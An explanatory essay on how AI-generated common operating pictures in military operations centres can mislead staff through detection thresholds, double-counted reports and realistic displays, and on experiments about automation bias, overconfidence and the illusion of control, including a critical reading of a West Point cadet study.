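# Automation bias and the illusion of control in military operations centres that use AI-generated common operating pictures

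## What an AI-generated operating picture is and how it can mislead

A common operating picture (COP) is a single display of friendly, enemy and civilian positions and events that several headquarters use at once. Staffs used to draw it by hand on a paper map. Today software builds it from radars, drone cameras, satellites, position beacons, databases and written reports, and redraws it as new data arrive. In an AI-generated COP, the software also detects, labels, merges or ranks much of what appears on the map before any person has checked it. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), an evaluation of language models in military decisions, lists a May 2024 contract to expand the system's AI-based sensor fusion and threat detection across the combatant commands, the large headquarters that run US operations around the world.

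Commanders have good reasons to want an AI-generated operating picture, since a headquarters takes in far more reports than its staff can read. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a review of AI systems that support military decisions, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) accept that such tools can add clarity and help with hard choices. But poor data can produce as tidy a map as good data, so users may trust it more than its accuracy warrants. They may also ignore a display that is right.

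Staff use the map in an operations centre, which may be a hall with a wall of screens or a few linked tents. Duty officers for intelligence, aircraft, artillery, supply and law sit at their own terminals, log events, answer questions from the headquarters above and pass orders to the units below. In the US Army, a current-operations cell keeps the COP up to date. Army doctrine, quoted in The Company Leader's *The Science of Control CUOPS* (2020), describes this cell as "the focal point for controlling the execution of operations". Staffs work in shifts, so an officer who comes on duty at six in the morning takes over a map that other people and machines made overnight, and few people in the room will ever see the objects it shows.

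Users of a common operating picture may not all see the same display. Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003) gives the Pentagon's official definition at the time as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command", but reports that the Pentagon was already moving towards pictures that each user would define. The *COP* entry in Militerm, Estonia's military term base, includes both the identical display and the tailored one. Headquarters share a pool of data, but two staffs can filter it differently and each assume that the other sees the same map.

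### From sensor to screen

The picture consists largely of tracks. A track is the symbol and data record for one detected object, such as a ship or an aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008), an instruction from the most senior US officers, set out how reports become tracks. It predates today's machine learning, but newer software still has to do most of the same jobs. An invented example will illustrate each step. A lorry with a long frame on its back is parked under trees at the edge of a village. It may be a rocket launcher, or it may be carrying pipes.

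Detection software searches each frame of a drone's video for patches that resemble a vehicle and keeps those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real vehicles. The staff can't question the patches that scored just below it, because the map doesn't show them. The drone also films only the ground along its route. Unless the map shows where and when sensors collected data, a field that was searched and found empty looks the same as one that no sensor has covered for a week.

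The model then classifies the object. It might score it 0.6 for "launcher", 0.35 for "civilian lorry" and 0.05 for anything else. If the system passes on only the top label, operators don't see that the model gave "civilian lorry" a score of 0.35. A score of 0.6 also doesn't guarantee that six in ten such objects are launchers, because that depends on how closely the scene resembles the images the model learned from. Probasco and colleagues use the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead pictures. A model that learned on Houston would not necessarily perform well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different, and operators can't always see the decline in performance. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among the tasks that leading general-purpose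 AI systems still struggled with in February 2026, though models have improved since.

The software then has to match the lorry with existing records. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define this step, correlation, as matching contact reports to the tracks already on the display. Suppose the display has a track from yesterday 300 metres away. If the software wrongly joins the two, the lorry acquires another vehicle's history, perhaps including a "hostile" tag that nobody on the present shift remembers the reason for. If it wrongly keeps them apart, the map shows two launchers where there is at most one. Matching can also draw on records of fixed sites. The American COP of 2008 included a national intelligence database of enemy sites, facilities and units, which analysts in many agencies updated. Each entry is only as accurate as its last revision, and a new satellite photograph of a building doesn't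 by itself correct the building's recorded purpose.

Data fusion combines the matched reports into one estimate of what is where. Suppose the drone image points to a launcher, an informant mentions rockets in the district, and a radio intercept points to a haulage firm. Fusion turns these into one position and one identity, perhaps with one confidence figure. A figure of 70% could mean that all three sources mildly favour "launcher", or that two strongly favour it and the third contradicts them. Staff would want to treat these cases differently, since they can often order another flight or make a phone call to investigate a contradiction, but they can't tell the cases apart if the display shows only the 70%.

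Many newer systems also rank what they have found. Probasco and colleagues list artillery target selection and the pairing of weapons with targets among the proposed uses of AI, along with language models that evaluate intelligence and generate courses of action. If the staff has time to examine only twenty objects and the lorry is ranked twenty-first, nobody will examine it. Ranking it third makes it seem more urgent, even though nobody has observed anything new about it. A language model that summarises the map in four lines of text also has to leave things out. Probasco and colleagues are particularly uneasy about products that vendors present as all-purpose assistants, because users will use them for tasks that nobody has tested.

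The lorry ends up as a red symbol on a map. The standard categories keep a little of the doubt, since they separate "suspect" and "unknown" from "hostile". It is harder to see how old the symbol's data is. A 2008 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff set desired limits on the age of a track's data: 3 minutes for anything in the air, 4 hours for friendly land units and 24 hours for hostile ones. An airliner at 800 kilometres an hour covers 40 kilometres in 3 minutes. If a lorry drove away an hour after the drone passed, its symbol could stay in the old position for most of a day and still meet the standard. The instruction also called for extreme caution in deleting tracks. That is sensible, because a deletion may discard something relevant, but it means old symbols tend to stay on the map.

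Filters remove more information. Special forces appear only where secrecy rules allow, and staff who have to type in reports by hand may enter only the most significant items. The US military has known about these losses for a long time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted recipients to understand the effects of filtering, and told track managers, the people who maintain the tracks, to explain to commanders how old the data were. They also pressed for more automatic feeds to reduce the track managers' workload, which is reasonable but may leave fewer people who know how a given symbol got onto the picture.

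### One report counted twice

Fusion can also create confidence out of nothing. Suppose the staff starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the lorry is a launcher. The drone's classifier then reports "launcher". In tests it has given that label to 80% of real launchers and to 20% of ordinary lorries, so the report is four times as likely if the object is a launcher as if it isn't. This figure of 4 is the report's likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies it into the odds:

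- One report: 1 × 4 = 4 to 1, which is 4/5, or 80%.
- Two independent reports: 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is 16/17, or 94%.
- Two copies of one report: 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 to 1, still 80%.

A copy of the drone report might arrive inside an intelligence summary from another headquarters that had read it. The copy should multiply the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged, because it would have arrived whether or not the lorry was a launcher. Software that treats the two reports as independent multiplies the odds by 4 again and displays 94%. Another copy would raise the figure to 98%.

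Counting a report twice spoils calibration, the match between how confident a person or system is and how often it is right. Among a hundred objects that reach 94% in this way, the staff would expect about 6 mistakes but get about 20. Even odds are also a generous starting assumption. If only one in ten such lorries is a launcher, one report brings the probability to 31%, and counting it twice brings the displayed figure to 64%, so the display shows a probable launcher even though there was no second observation.

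Software can in principle catch exact copies by checking where each report came from. Partly dependent reports are harder to handle. Suppose a second drone photographs the lorry and the same classifier reads the image. If the lorry is a launcher, the classifier repeats its label 90% of the time. If the lorry is carrying pipes, the classifier still repeats the label 60% of the time, because of the long frame. The second report therefore multiplies the odds that the lorry is a launcher by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which brings the correct confidence to 86%. The staff has images from two aircraft, but because the same classifier read both, the second report adds much less evidence than an independent one would.

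Engineers use the term data incest for counting the same data more than once as if each copy were independent. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, reproduces the problem in a simulation with three moving objects, two sensors and two fusion nodes. In one version, data from one sensor reach the top node twice, directly and through the other node. The other version removes the second route. Both versions use identical measurements, but the network with the duplicate route reports less uncertainty about the objects' positions and speeds. The tutorial warns that a naive observer might mistake this for better performance. This single demonstration on a toy network can't show how often fielded systems make the error, but it does show that the error can look like an improvement to the user.

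### Following and rejecting advice

The faults described so far are in the software. The outcome also depends on how a person uses the output, because these are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a person formally makes. Ideally, the display improves that person's situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding its significance and anticipating what comes next. A map of tracks helps most directly with perception.

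Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, even against available contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong output, for example by ordering a strike on a lorry carrying pipes that the system has labelled a launcher. In an omission error, the person fails to notice or act because the system flagged nothing, as when a convoy drives past a real launcher that the detector missed. Automation bias can also occur with software that isn't AI. Kahn and colleagues include the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters while those in charge accepted its figures against substantial contrary evidence. They also quote a researcher who blames management more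 than technology, and in large organisations the two explanations are hard to separate.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting an automated output that is better than one's own judgement. Four outcomes are therefore possible whenever a system gives advice:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Needless rejection; algorithm aversion if it is a habit |
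| **The advice is wrong** | Commission error, or omission error if the system was silent | Correct override |

The table includes cases where the picture shows nothing because staffs treat these as advice. They read an empty stretch of road on the map as a recommendation that the convoy can use it.

A single disaster in the bottom-left cell doesn't prove automation bias. Someone who follows a system that is right 95% of the time will sometimes follow it into an error, though relying on it may still have been wise. To show bias, an investigator needs either the rates in all four cells or evidence that the person had good contrary information and didn't use it. Accident reports seldom include the rates because investigations don't cover the days when the advice was right.

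More scepticism does not always help either. If a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an officer who overrides 20 answers, of which 5 were wrong and 15 right, lowers the score to 80. An officer who overrides 12, of which 8 were wrong and 4 right, raises it to 94. Overriding improves the score only if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. The score also counts all errors equally, though in war some are worse than others. A commander may reasonably leave several real launchers alone to avoid killing the driver of one lorry carrying pipes, but may judge differently if the launchers are about to fire on a town.

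### Correct, complete and under control

People who discuss overconfidence in operations centres often conflate three beliefs: that an item on the display is correct, that the display is complete, and that seeing the battle means controlling it. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

The easiest thing to test is whether the displayed items are correct. Investigators can take a sample of the tracks the system labelled "launcher", find out what the objects were, and compare the result with the confidence the system displayed. Even a good result would not show whether other launchers were missing from the screen.

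Testing whether a picture is complete requires knowing what was really there. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a US standard for judging the shared map of aircraft, scores completeness separately from the accuracy of positions and the correctness of identities. It rightly scores commonality separately too, because every headquarters can have the same wrong picture. Software that computes these scores needs the objects' true positions as an input, as Stone Soup's *Track-to-truth metrics* specifies. Exercise umpires have that information, but a staff at war generally doesn't and can't get it from the display. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (2012) defines the tactical picture that feeds the COP as "an accurate and complete display" of the relevant data. That is a sensible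 aim, but using it as a definition can encourage officers to assume the picture is accurate and complete when they should check.

The belief in control also appears in official doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2008 that a properly managed COP allows commanders to "create and control the operational environment dynamics and not react to them". This belief can be an illusion of control, a term the psychologist Ellen Langer introduced in experiments on games of chance, which means believing that one's actions govern an outcome more than they do. Trusting a wrong symbol, or assuming a road is empty because the map shows nothing on it, is a different kind of mistake. Commanders do have some control, since one who sees the launcher early can send the convoy another way, but the enemy also makes choices. Probasco and colleagues compare the remaining uncertainty to that of a fair coin,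 where past tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time but can't reveal the next result. Even a complete and accurate map would not show what the launcher's crew will do next. Testing whether a commander's sense of control is justified would require comparing what he expected his orders to achieve with what happened, and estimating how much of that would have happened without them.

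## Experiments on rich displays, extra information and confidence

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, predicted that people would be too confident of winning a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as competition, choice or familiar materials. In one experiment, people cut cards against either a confident or a nervous opponent, although the opponent's nerves don't affect which card comes up.

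Her best-known experiment was a lottery among office workers. As Clark and Wohl (2021) describe it, each $1 ticket was a card with a football player's picture, and 27 workers chose their own card while the rest had no choice. When the workers could later sell their tickets, those who had chosen were about twice as likely to refuse, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

Refusing to sell a ticket is only indirect evidence of a belief about winning, since someone might refuse because he would hate to sell a winning ticket he had picked himself. *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reports a more direct test, in which having a choice made people feel luckier and think they were more likely to win. In its other studies, people behaved as though they could pass their luck on to a wheel of fortune. They may have believed more in their luck than in the effect of their actions.

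Attempts to repeat Langer's results have often failed. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber, who reported in 1995 that their four replication experiments had failed. They also found no published replication of the lottery-ticket experiment in the research on social psychology and decisions. In a later experiment modelled on another of Langer's lotteries, stating the odds of winning reduced the illusion without removing it, but familiar symbols didn't have the effect that Langer had reported.

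Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) initially expected the effect of choice to be robust, but concluded that it rarely occurs in well-controlled experiments. They think that when it does occur, it is because some people already believe that identical options differ. For example, someone who thinks 7 is lucky will choose ticket 7 and then value it highly, so the choice reflects a belief he already held.

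This matters for commanders because their options usually do differ. A commander who picks one of three routes for a convoy has some influence over what happens to it, and may be right to feel more in control than someone who had no say. Langer's lotteries also had no map, and she didn't vary how much of the situation people could see, so her results provide little support for the idea that a richer display makes a commander feel more in control.

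### More information and more confidence

There is better evidence that extra information can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Clinical psychologists are usually much surer of their conclusions by the time they write a report than when they first approach the case. A 1965 experiment found that added information raised confidence but hardly changed accuracy. Earlier research had found that experienced psychologists were less confident in their diagnoses than less experienced people, so practice may teach some caution.

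Slovic's 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described a similar result among expert handicappers, who predict horse races from past performance. Big Al (2020) reposted the passage in *Study of Horse Handicappers*. Eight handicappers chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables they most wanted from a list of 88. They then predicted the top five horses, in order, in 40 past races with the horses' identities removed. They did this four times, once with each amount of information, and stated their confidence in each prediction.

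On average, the handicappers were as accurate with 5 variables as with 40. As they received more variables, three of the eight became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. If each handicapper's confidence had been as likely to fall as to rise, the chance of all eight rising would have been 1 in 256. Even this small sample is therefore good evidence that the extra information raised confidence. It is much weaker evidence that the information did not improve accuracy, because a modest gain could easily go undetected among eight people.

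The handicappers also became less consistent with more variables, changing their rankings more often when they judged the same race a second time. Popular retellings add that with 5 variables they were 17% accurate and 19% confident, but the text of Slovic's talk doesn't give the figures, which were in a chart in a handout. If those numbers are right, the handicappers were well calibrated at first and became poorly calibrated as they received more information.

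One possible reason is that the variables overlapped. They all came from charts of the horses' past performances, so many probably repeated some of the same information. A person who counts each variable as fresh evidence will become too confident, just as fusion software's estimates become too certain when it counts one report twice. Extra information can also distract. *Additional information*, a text on decision-making, includes a 2007 experiment by Hall and colleagues in which people predicted basketball games less accurately when they also knew the teams' names.

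Suppose an intelligence officer in an operations centre judges whether each of 100 vehicles is a launcher or a lorry. He feels 60% sure each time and gets 60 right. With three more video feeds, he feels 85% sure but still gets 60 right. If his commander acts only on judgements with at least 80% confidence, the commander could now act on all 100 judgements instead of none, although 40 are wrong.

Accuracy sometimes rises along with confidence. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, thousands of people predicted the outcomes of hundreds of events. Their forecasts became more accurate as information came in, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. The tournament provides far more evidence than the study of eight handicappers, but its organisers had structured the questions and the forecasters' interactions to improve the forecasts.

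Better data can help military planners too. In another experiment, two groups planned an embassy evacuation, and the group with timely, accurate and complete information produced plans that scored significantly better than those of the group with poorer information. An AI-generated operating picture may improve the quality of a staff's data, or it may only add to the amount.

### Realistic displays

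A display can also gain users' trust by looking like the real world. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, reviewed a series of studies for the US Navy in which users preferred realistic displays and expected to perform better with them, but performed worse. They define naive realism as misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. They think it arises because seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, even though people take in only a small part of a scene and the brain fills in the rest.

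Some of the studies compared miniature three-dimensional models of ships and aircraft with flat military symbols. Users were enthusiastic about the models, but identified objects better with the symbols in naming, memory and search tasks. Many aircraft look alike, and so do their models, whereas designers made the symbols easy to tell apart. A model also has to show several things through its shape and angle alone. In one of Smallman and St. John's illustrations, two aircraft appear to point the same way, but one is flying level to the southeast and the other is descending to the east.

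Three-dimensional views also make distances hard to judge. In a perspective view of flat ground, an object twice as far away looks half as wide, but the ground it covers from front to back shrinks to about a quarter. Smallman and St. John found that people tend to assume both shrink at the same rate. Someone who makes this mistake will judge a 1-kilometre gap between two distant ships, one behind the other, to be about 500 metres. A large sample of psychology students made the same mistake in 71% of their perspective drawings. People seldom notice it in daily life because the errors are negligible within arm's reach, where they can check what they see by touch.

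Users of naval displays that update in real time often missed changes that happened while they were interrupted. On a busy display, their detection of changes could be close to chance even when they watched throughout, yet they were overconfident in their ability to spot them. This is the Navy result most relevant to a COP, because a duty officer who has watched the map for an hour may reasonably think he would have noticed a track change from "unknown" to "hostile".

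Smallman and St. John tested two aids for this problem. A table that automatically listed important changes cut response times by as much as 80% and eliminated missed changes. The other aid let users replay recent events at high speed. Users did worse with it than with no aid, because they missed new changes while watching old ones. Many participants and fellow researchers had expected the replay to be useful.

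The review is somewhat limited as evidence because it gives few sample sizes and its authors were assessing their own theory and, in the table of changes, their own invention. Preferring a display is also different from being overconfident in a particular answer. Still, later research supports the main finding. *Naïve Realism* (2011), a review with almost the same title, reports that greater realism often impairs performance. Map studies have found that people are more confident in realistic displays even though tasks take more time and effort with them. In *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012) tested whether people understand which display suits a task. Their participants chose a map and performed a task with it, and they included meteorologists as well as novices, according to *Decision making with visualizations*.

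Stevens and Carlson point out in *Is simpler always better?* that detail helps with some spatial judgements but overloads people in others. They expected it to help people judge orientation, which requires imagining a place from a new viewpoint.

Much of a COP already consists of flat symbols, so the Navy studies partly support the usual design, although a symbol that is easy to recognise can still be the wrong one. The warnings about realism apply more to drone video, three-dimensional terrain and constant updating.

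### More reports in a simulated command task

Two experiments from 2016, by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and several universities, came closer to the work of a headquarters. In the first, 24 civilian employees of the laboratory each directed four units around a grid map to capture targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds and stayed in place until a unit reached it. The map didn't show the targets, so participants had to locate them from short text reports. Each report had a 50% chance of naming the right square and was otherwise one square off, horizontally or vertically.

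Extra reports were valuable in this task. If one report places a target at C7, there is a 50% chance that it is there and a 12.5% chance for each of the four neighbouring squares, ignoring the edges of the map. If a second, independent report also says C7, the probability rises to 80%:

- Both reports are right: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Both are wrong in the same way: 4 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.0625.
- Probability that the target is at C7: 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 80%.

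Reports that disagree can be even more useful. If one gives the target's position as C7 and the other as C9, the target must be at C8, the only square within both reports' margins of error.

Each participant worked with one, five and nine reports per target in separate rounds of 18 targets. Capture times averaged 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers also wrote a program that combined the reports perfectly, and it captured targets much faster when it had more of them, so the extra reports did contain useful information. With only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the extra reports, but people clearly got far less out of them than the program did.

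This result partly supports automated data fusion, because the program did the job of fusion software better than people did under time pressure. However, the program had the advantage of information on how often the reports were wrong and what form the errors took, which software in the field may lack.

The second experiment used 28 pairs of university volunteers, mostly to study how people share information. One person in each pair read the intelligence and marked likely locations, and the other moved the units. In some pairs both people could see everything, while in others each person saw only the shared map and the information for their own role. Full sharing had no significant effect on capture times, but it lowered people's ratings of their own situation awareness, from 3.32 to 3.04 on a four-point scale, and their trust in their partner, from 3.76 to 3.42.

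The reports in this experiment came from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Average capture time was 11.2 seconds when the display labelled the sources correctly, 13.2 seconds with no labels and 17.0 seconds when the labels were reversed. Participants relied on the labels enough that false ones slowed them down, even though each capture or failure gave them some evidence about which source to believe.

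The lower awareness ratings suggest that seeing more doesn't always make people surer. A lot of information in a fast task can leave people feeling less aware of what is happening, whereas the handicappers were studying a fixed set of facts about each race. Self-rated awareness isn't quite the same as confidence in a decision, though. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, warn that such ratings reflect how people judge themselves more than how well they understand a situation.

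Cummings and colleagues also describe an experiment in which operators supervised cruise missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both slow and fast tempos, even though the operators gave only high-level instructions. In preliminary tests of another missile display, military users complained that a detailed version gave them too much work, but that a simpler graphical version left out details they needed to understand the problem.

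### Applying the results to operations centres

The evidence is strongest for a link between information and confidence. The clinicians and handicappers became surer as they learned more. Overconfidence is common even without a rich display. In one series of experiments on other kinds of judgement, about 80% of participants in each study were overconfident. Whether accuracy also rises seems to depend on the task and on how people work. The tournament forecasters show that people can become both surer and more accurate, so a staff that grows more confident after adding a new feed isn't necessarily making a mistake.

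An operations centre has some of the conditions that could spoil calibration. Many of its feeds overlap, and staff may never learn whether a symbol was correct, whereas a forecaster eventually finds out whether an election took place. An officer who labels a lorry as a launcher may hear nothing more about it, particularly if nobody visits the site after a strike. Unlike the laboratory participants, however, staff can telephone another headquarters, order a second flight or ask a colleague who disagrees. If a colleague is looking at the same display, his agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

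The evidence linking displays to a feeling of control is much weaker. Langer studied control without displays, and the display studies measured preference, confidence or performance, but not how far people thought their actions determined the outcome. A commander might believe every symbol on the map and still expect the enemy to surprise him. Watching a battle in real time could plausibly make it feel more controllable, but the experiments on choice are too contested to establish this, and the Army experiment suggests that some displays may have the opposite effect.

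The conditions in these experiments were also very different from those in a real headquarters. Most participants worked alone or in pairs on short tasks, with no lives at stake, and few studies used a live picture fed by many sensors. Cerar (2011) wrote that high-fidelity information systems were already common in command and control, although their effects on decision-making were not yet well understood.

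A better test would give experienced staffs an exercise with the same events but either a plain or a rich picture. Umpires would pause the exercise at intervals and ask the officers how sure they were of particular symbols, how many enemy units they thought the map had missed, and what they expected their next order to achieve. By checking the three answers separately, the umpires might find that a staff was well calibrated about the symbols on its map but badly overconfident that areas without symbols held no enemy units.

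## Experiments on whether people follow wrong machine advice

Psychologists have tested how people respond to wrong advice from a machine since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These participants missed events that the computer failed to mention, and followed some wrong recommendations even though fully reliable instruments contradicted them. Participants without the computer did better at monitoring. The usual explanation is that people use an aid's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and checking it themselves.

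Cummings (2004) argued against high levels of automation in time-critical work such as military command, because conditions keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested several aids in a simulated targeting task. Reliable aids sped up decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate. When the aids were usually right, errors by those that recommended a decision reduced accuracy more than errors by an aid that only organised the information.

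### Why better aids can lead to more missed errors

People can become worse at catching an aid's errors as the aid improves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

One likely reason is that checking takes effort and seldom reveals a mistake when the aid is good. An officer who checks the labels will soon find a mistake if the system mislabels one vehicle in five, but if it mislabels one in fifty, he may check all morning and find nothing, so he starts to check less. He also gets less practice at recognising mistakes.

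Staff can miss more errors when a system becomes more accurate, because they trust it more. Suppose a system labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 50 wrong, and the staff catch 40 of these errors and miss 10. A new version gets only 20 wrong, but the staff trust it so much that they catch 5 and miss 15. If they caught more than half of the new version's errors, fewer wrong labels would get through than before. Less checking also leaves them time for other work.

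The review compared constant and varying accuracy, which isn't quite the same as comparing high and low accuracy. An aid that sometimes performs badly may keep its users alert by reminding them that it can fail.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with help from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In an operations centre, accepting a label may take no action, while challenging it could mean telephoning another headquarters and waiting for an answer.

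### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Most earlier experiments were small, and few used military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final journal version 2024) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or to an adversary. They practised on five pictures, with feedback, and then did ten more rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. It also varied at random whether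 the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index of AI background. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index switched answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as AI background increased, then fell to 16% at the top of the index. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

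The evidence for the rise is better than the evidence for the fall, because the survey included few people who knew much about AI. The average score on the index was only 0.23, and just 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The published coefficients give a switching rate of 16% at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the coefficients give about 19%, close to the rate at the bottom of the index. The unadjusted rates also rise and then fall, so the general shape may be right, but the 16% figure is an extrapolation.

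The curve also shows how much people relied on the advice, not how many errors they made, and people who switched after right advice benefited from it. Horowitz and Kahn separately analysed switches by people who had done badly in practice. Among those with the least AI background, about 50% of these switches corrected a mistake and the rest introduced one. Among those with the most, nearly 70% corrected a mistake.

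People also took some account of their own ability. Those who got every practice picture right switched after 18% of AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Respondents switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

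Kahn and colleagues thought cadets might be either more or less prone to automation bias than civilians. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might be tempted to delegate decisions to a machine, but West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. Either way, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than civilians.

To measure errors, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. They counted switching to a wrong AI answer as automation bias, and failing to follow a right one as algorithm aversion.

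| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592 trials) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516 trials) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592 trials) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The cadets' 3.9% is a share of 516 trials that seem to include right advice as well as wrong, so it doesn't mean that cadets accepted about one in 25 pieces of wrong advice. Cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds. Applying that percentage to the easier rounds gives 519 trials with advice, close to the published 516. The same calculation for civilians gives 1,580, close to the published 1,592.

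If about half of this advice was wrong, the cadets followed 20 of roughly 258 pieces of wrong advice, or 7.8%, and the civilians followed 143 of roughly 796, or 18%. These rates are very close to the adjusted estimates, which come from a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, but this seems to make little difference. The adjusted estimates are higher than the rates across all trials mainly because they leave out the trials with right advice, and they are the better guide to how people respond when an aid is wrong.

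Even these figures probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it could mislead only people whose first answer was right. Anyone whose first answer was wrong already agreed with it. The cadets probably gave more right first answers, so the advice had more chances to mislead them, which makes their lower rate more impressive.

### Did participants reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues' measure of algorithm aversion seems to include people who had nothing to change, so their results may overstate how common it is. They conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias among both cadets and civilians, and describe cadets as no better than civilians at accepting right advice.

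A cadet might correctly identify an aircraft as hostile and keep that answer because the AI agrees. If the trial is counted as a failure to switch after correct advice, this agreement is recorded as aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals roughly match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice.

Most of the 229 cases counted as aversion could be cases in which the cadets already agreed with the AI. If they received correct advice about 258 times, and their first answers were as accurate as in practice, they would already have agreed with it about 200 times. The time limits and hidden features may have made their first answers less accurate than in practice, so the number of agreements could be lower. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence in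 their own judgement, without distrusting the AI.

The cadets switched after 6.5% of AI advice and 6.1% of human advice, a difference that could easily be chance. This also casts doubt on the idea that they disliked algorithms. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds, whoever advised them. How well tested the adviser was made more difference. They switched after 8.5% of advice from well-tested advisers and 4.6% of advice from those still in testing.

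Kahn and colleagues give overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians in the text, but 14% and 23% in their tables of summary statistics. They don't explain the difference. Cadets switched less than civilians in both sets of figures, but it is unclear how often either group changed its answers.

The advice was also right only about half the time, because the survey chose at random whether it would be correct. That is no better than guessing between two answers, and participants could not tell this from the descriptions. A cadet who could identify 77% of the aircraft alone would have done best to ignore the adviser, so it seems wrong to call rejecting the advice algorithm aversion. The experiment can show whether wrong advice misled people, but it is a poor test of whether they would accept help from a good system.

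### What the cadets' results mean for staff officers

Military education may explain why the cadets did better, but Kahn and colleagues didn't compare cadets before and after training. Cadets may have differed from civilians before they arrived at West Point, or taken the survey more seriously. In the statistical model, neither AI background nor practice score had a significant effect on whether someone followed wrong advice. This weakens the case that lessons about AI made the difference, though general military training still could have. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* therefore goes further than the evidence. In the article, Horowitz calls the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now".

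Timing also complicates the comparison, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely available. Kahn and colleagues think the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and they doubt that the average person's understanding of AI had changed much. They accept that greater exposure to AI tools explains some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background. People who have seen a chatbot make things up may be more cautious about advice from any algorithm. A new civilian survey would show how much the difference in timing matters.

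The task also differed from work with a COP in ways that could make automation bias look rarer than it is. Participants answered before they saw the advice, but an officer who opens an AI-generated COP sees the label first and may never form a separate opinion. Participants also had a picture to look at and only one object to identify, whereas an officer may be responsible for hundreds of tracks and see none of the original images. On the other hand, an officer has colleagues to consult and usually more than ten seconds to decide.

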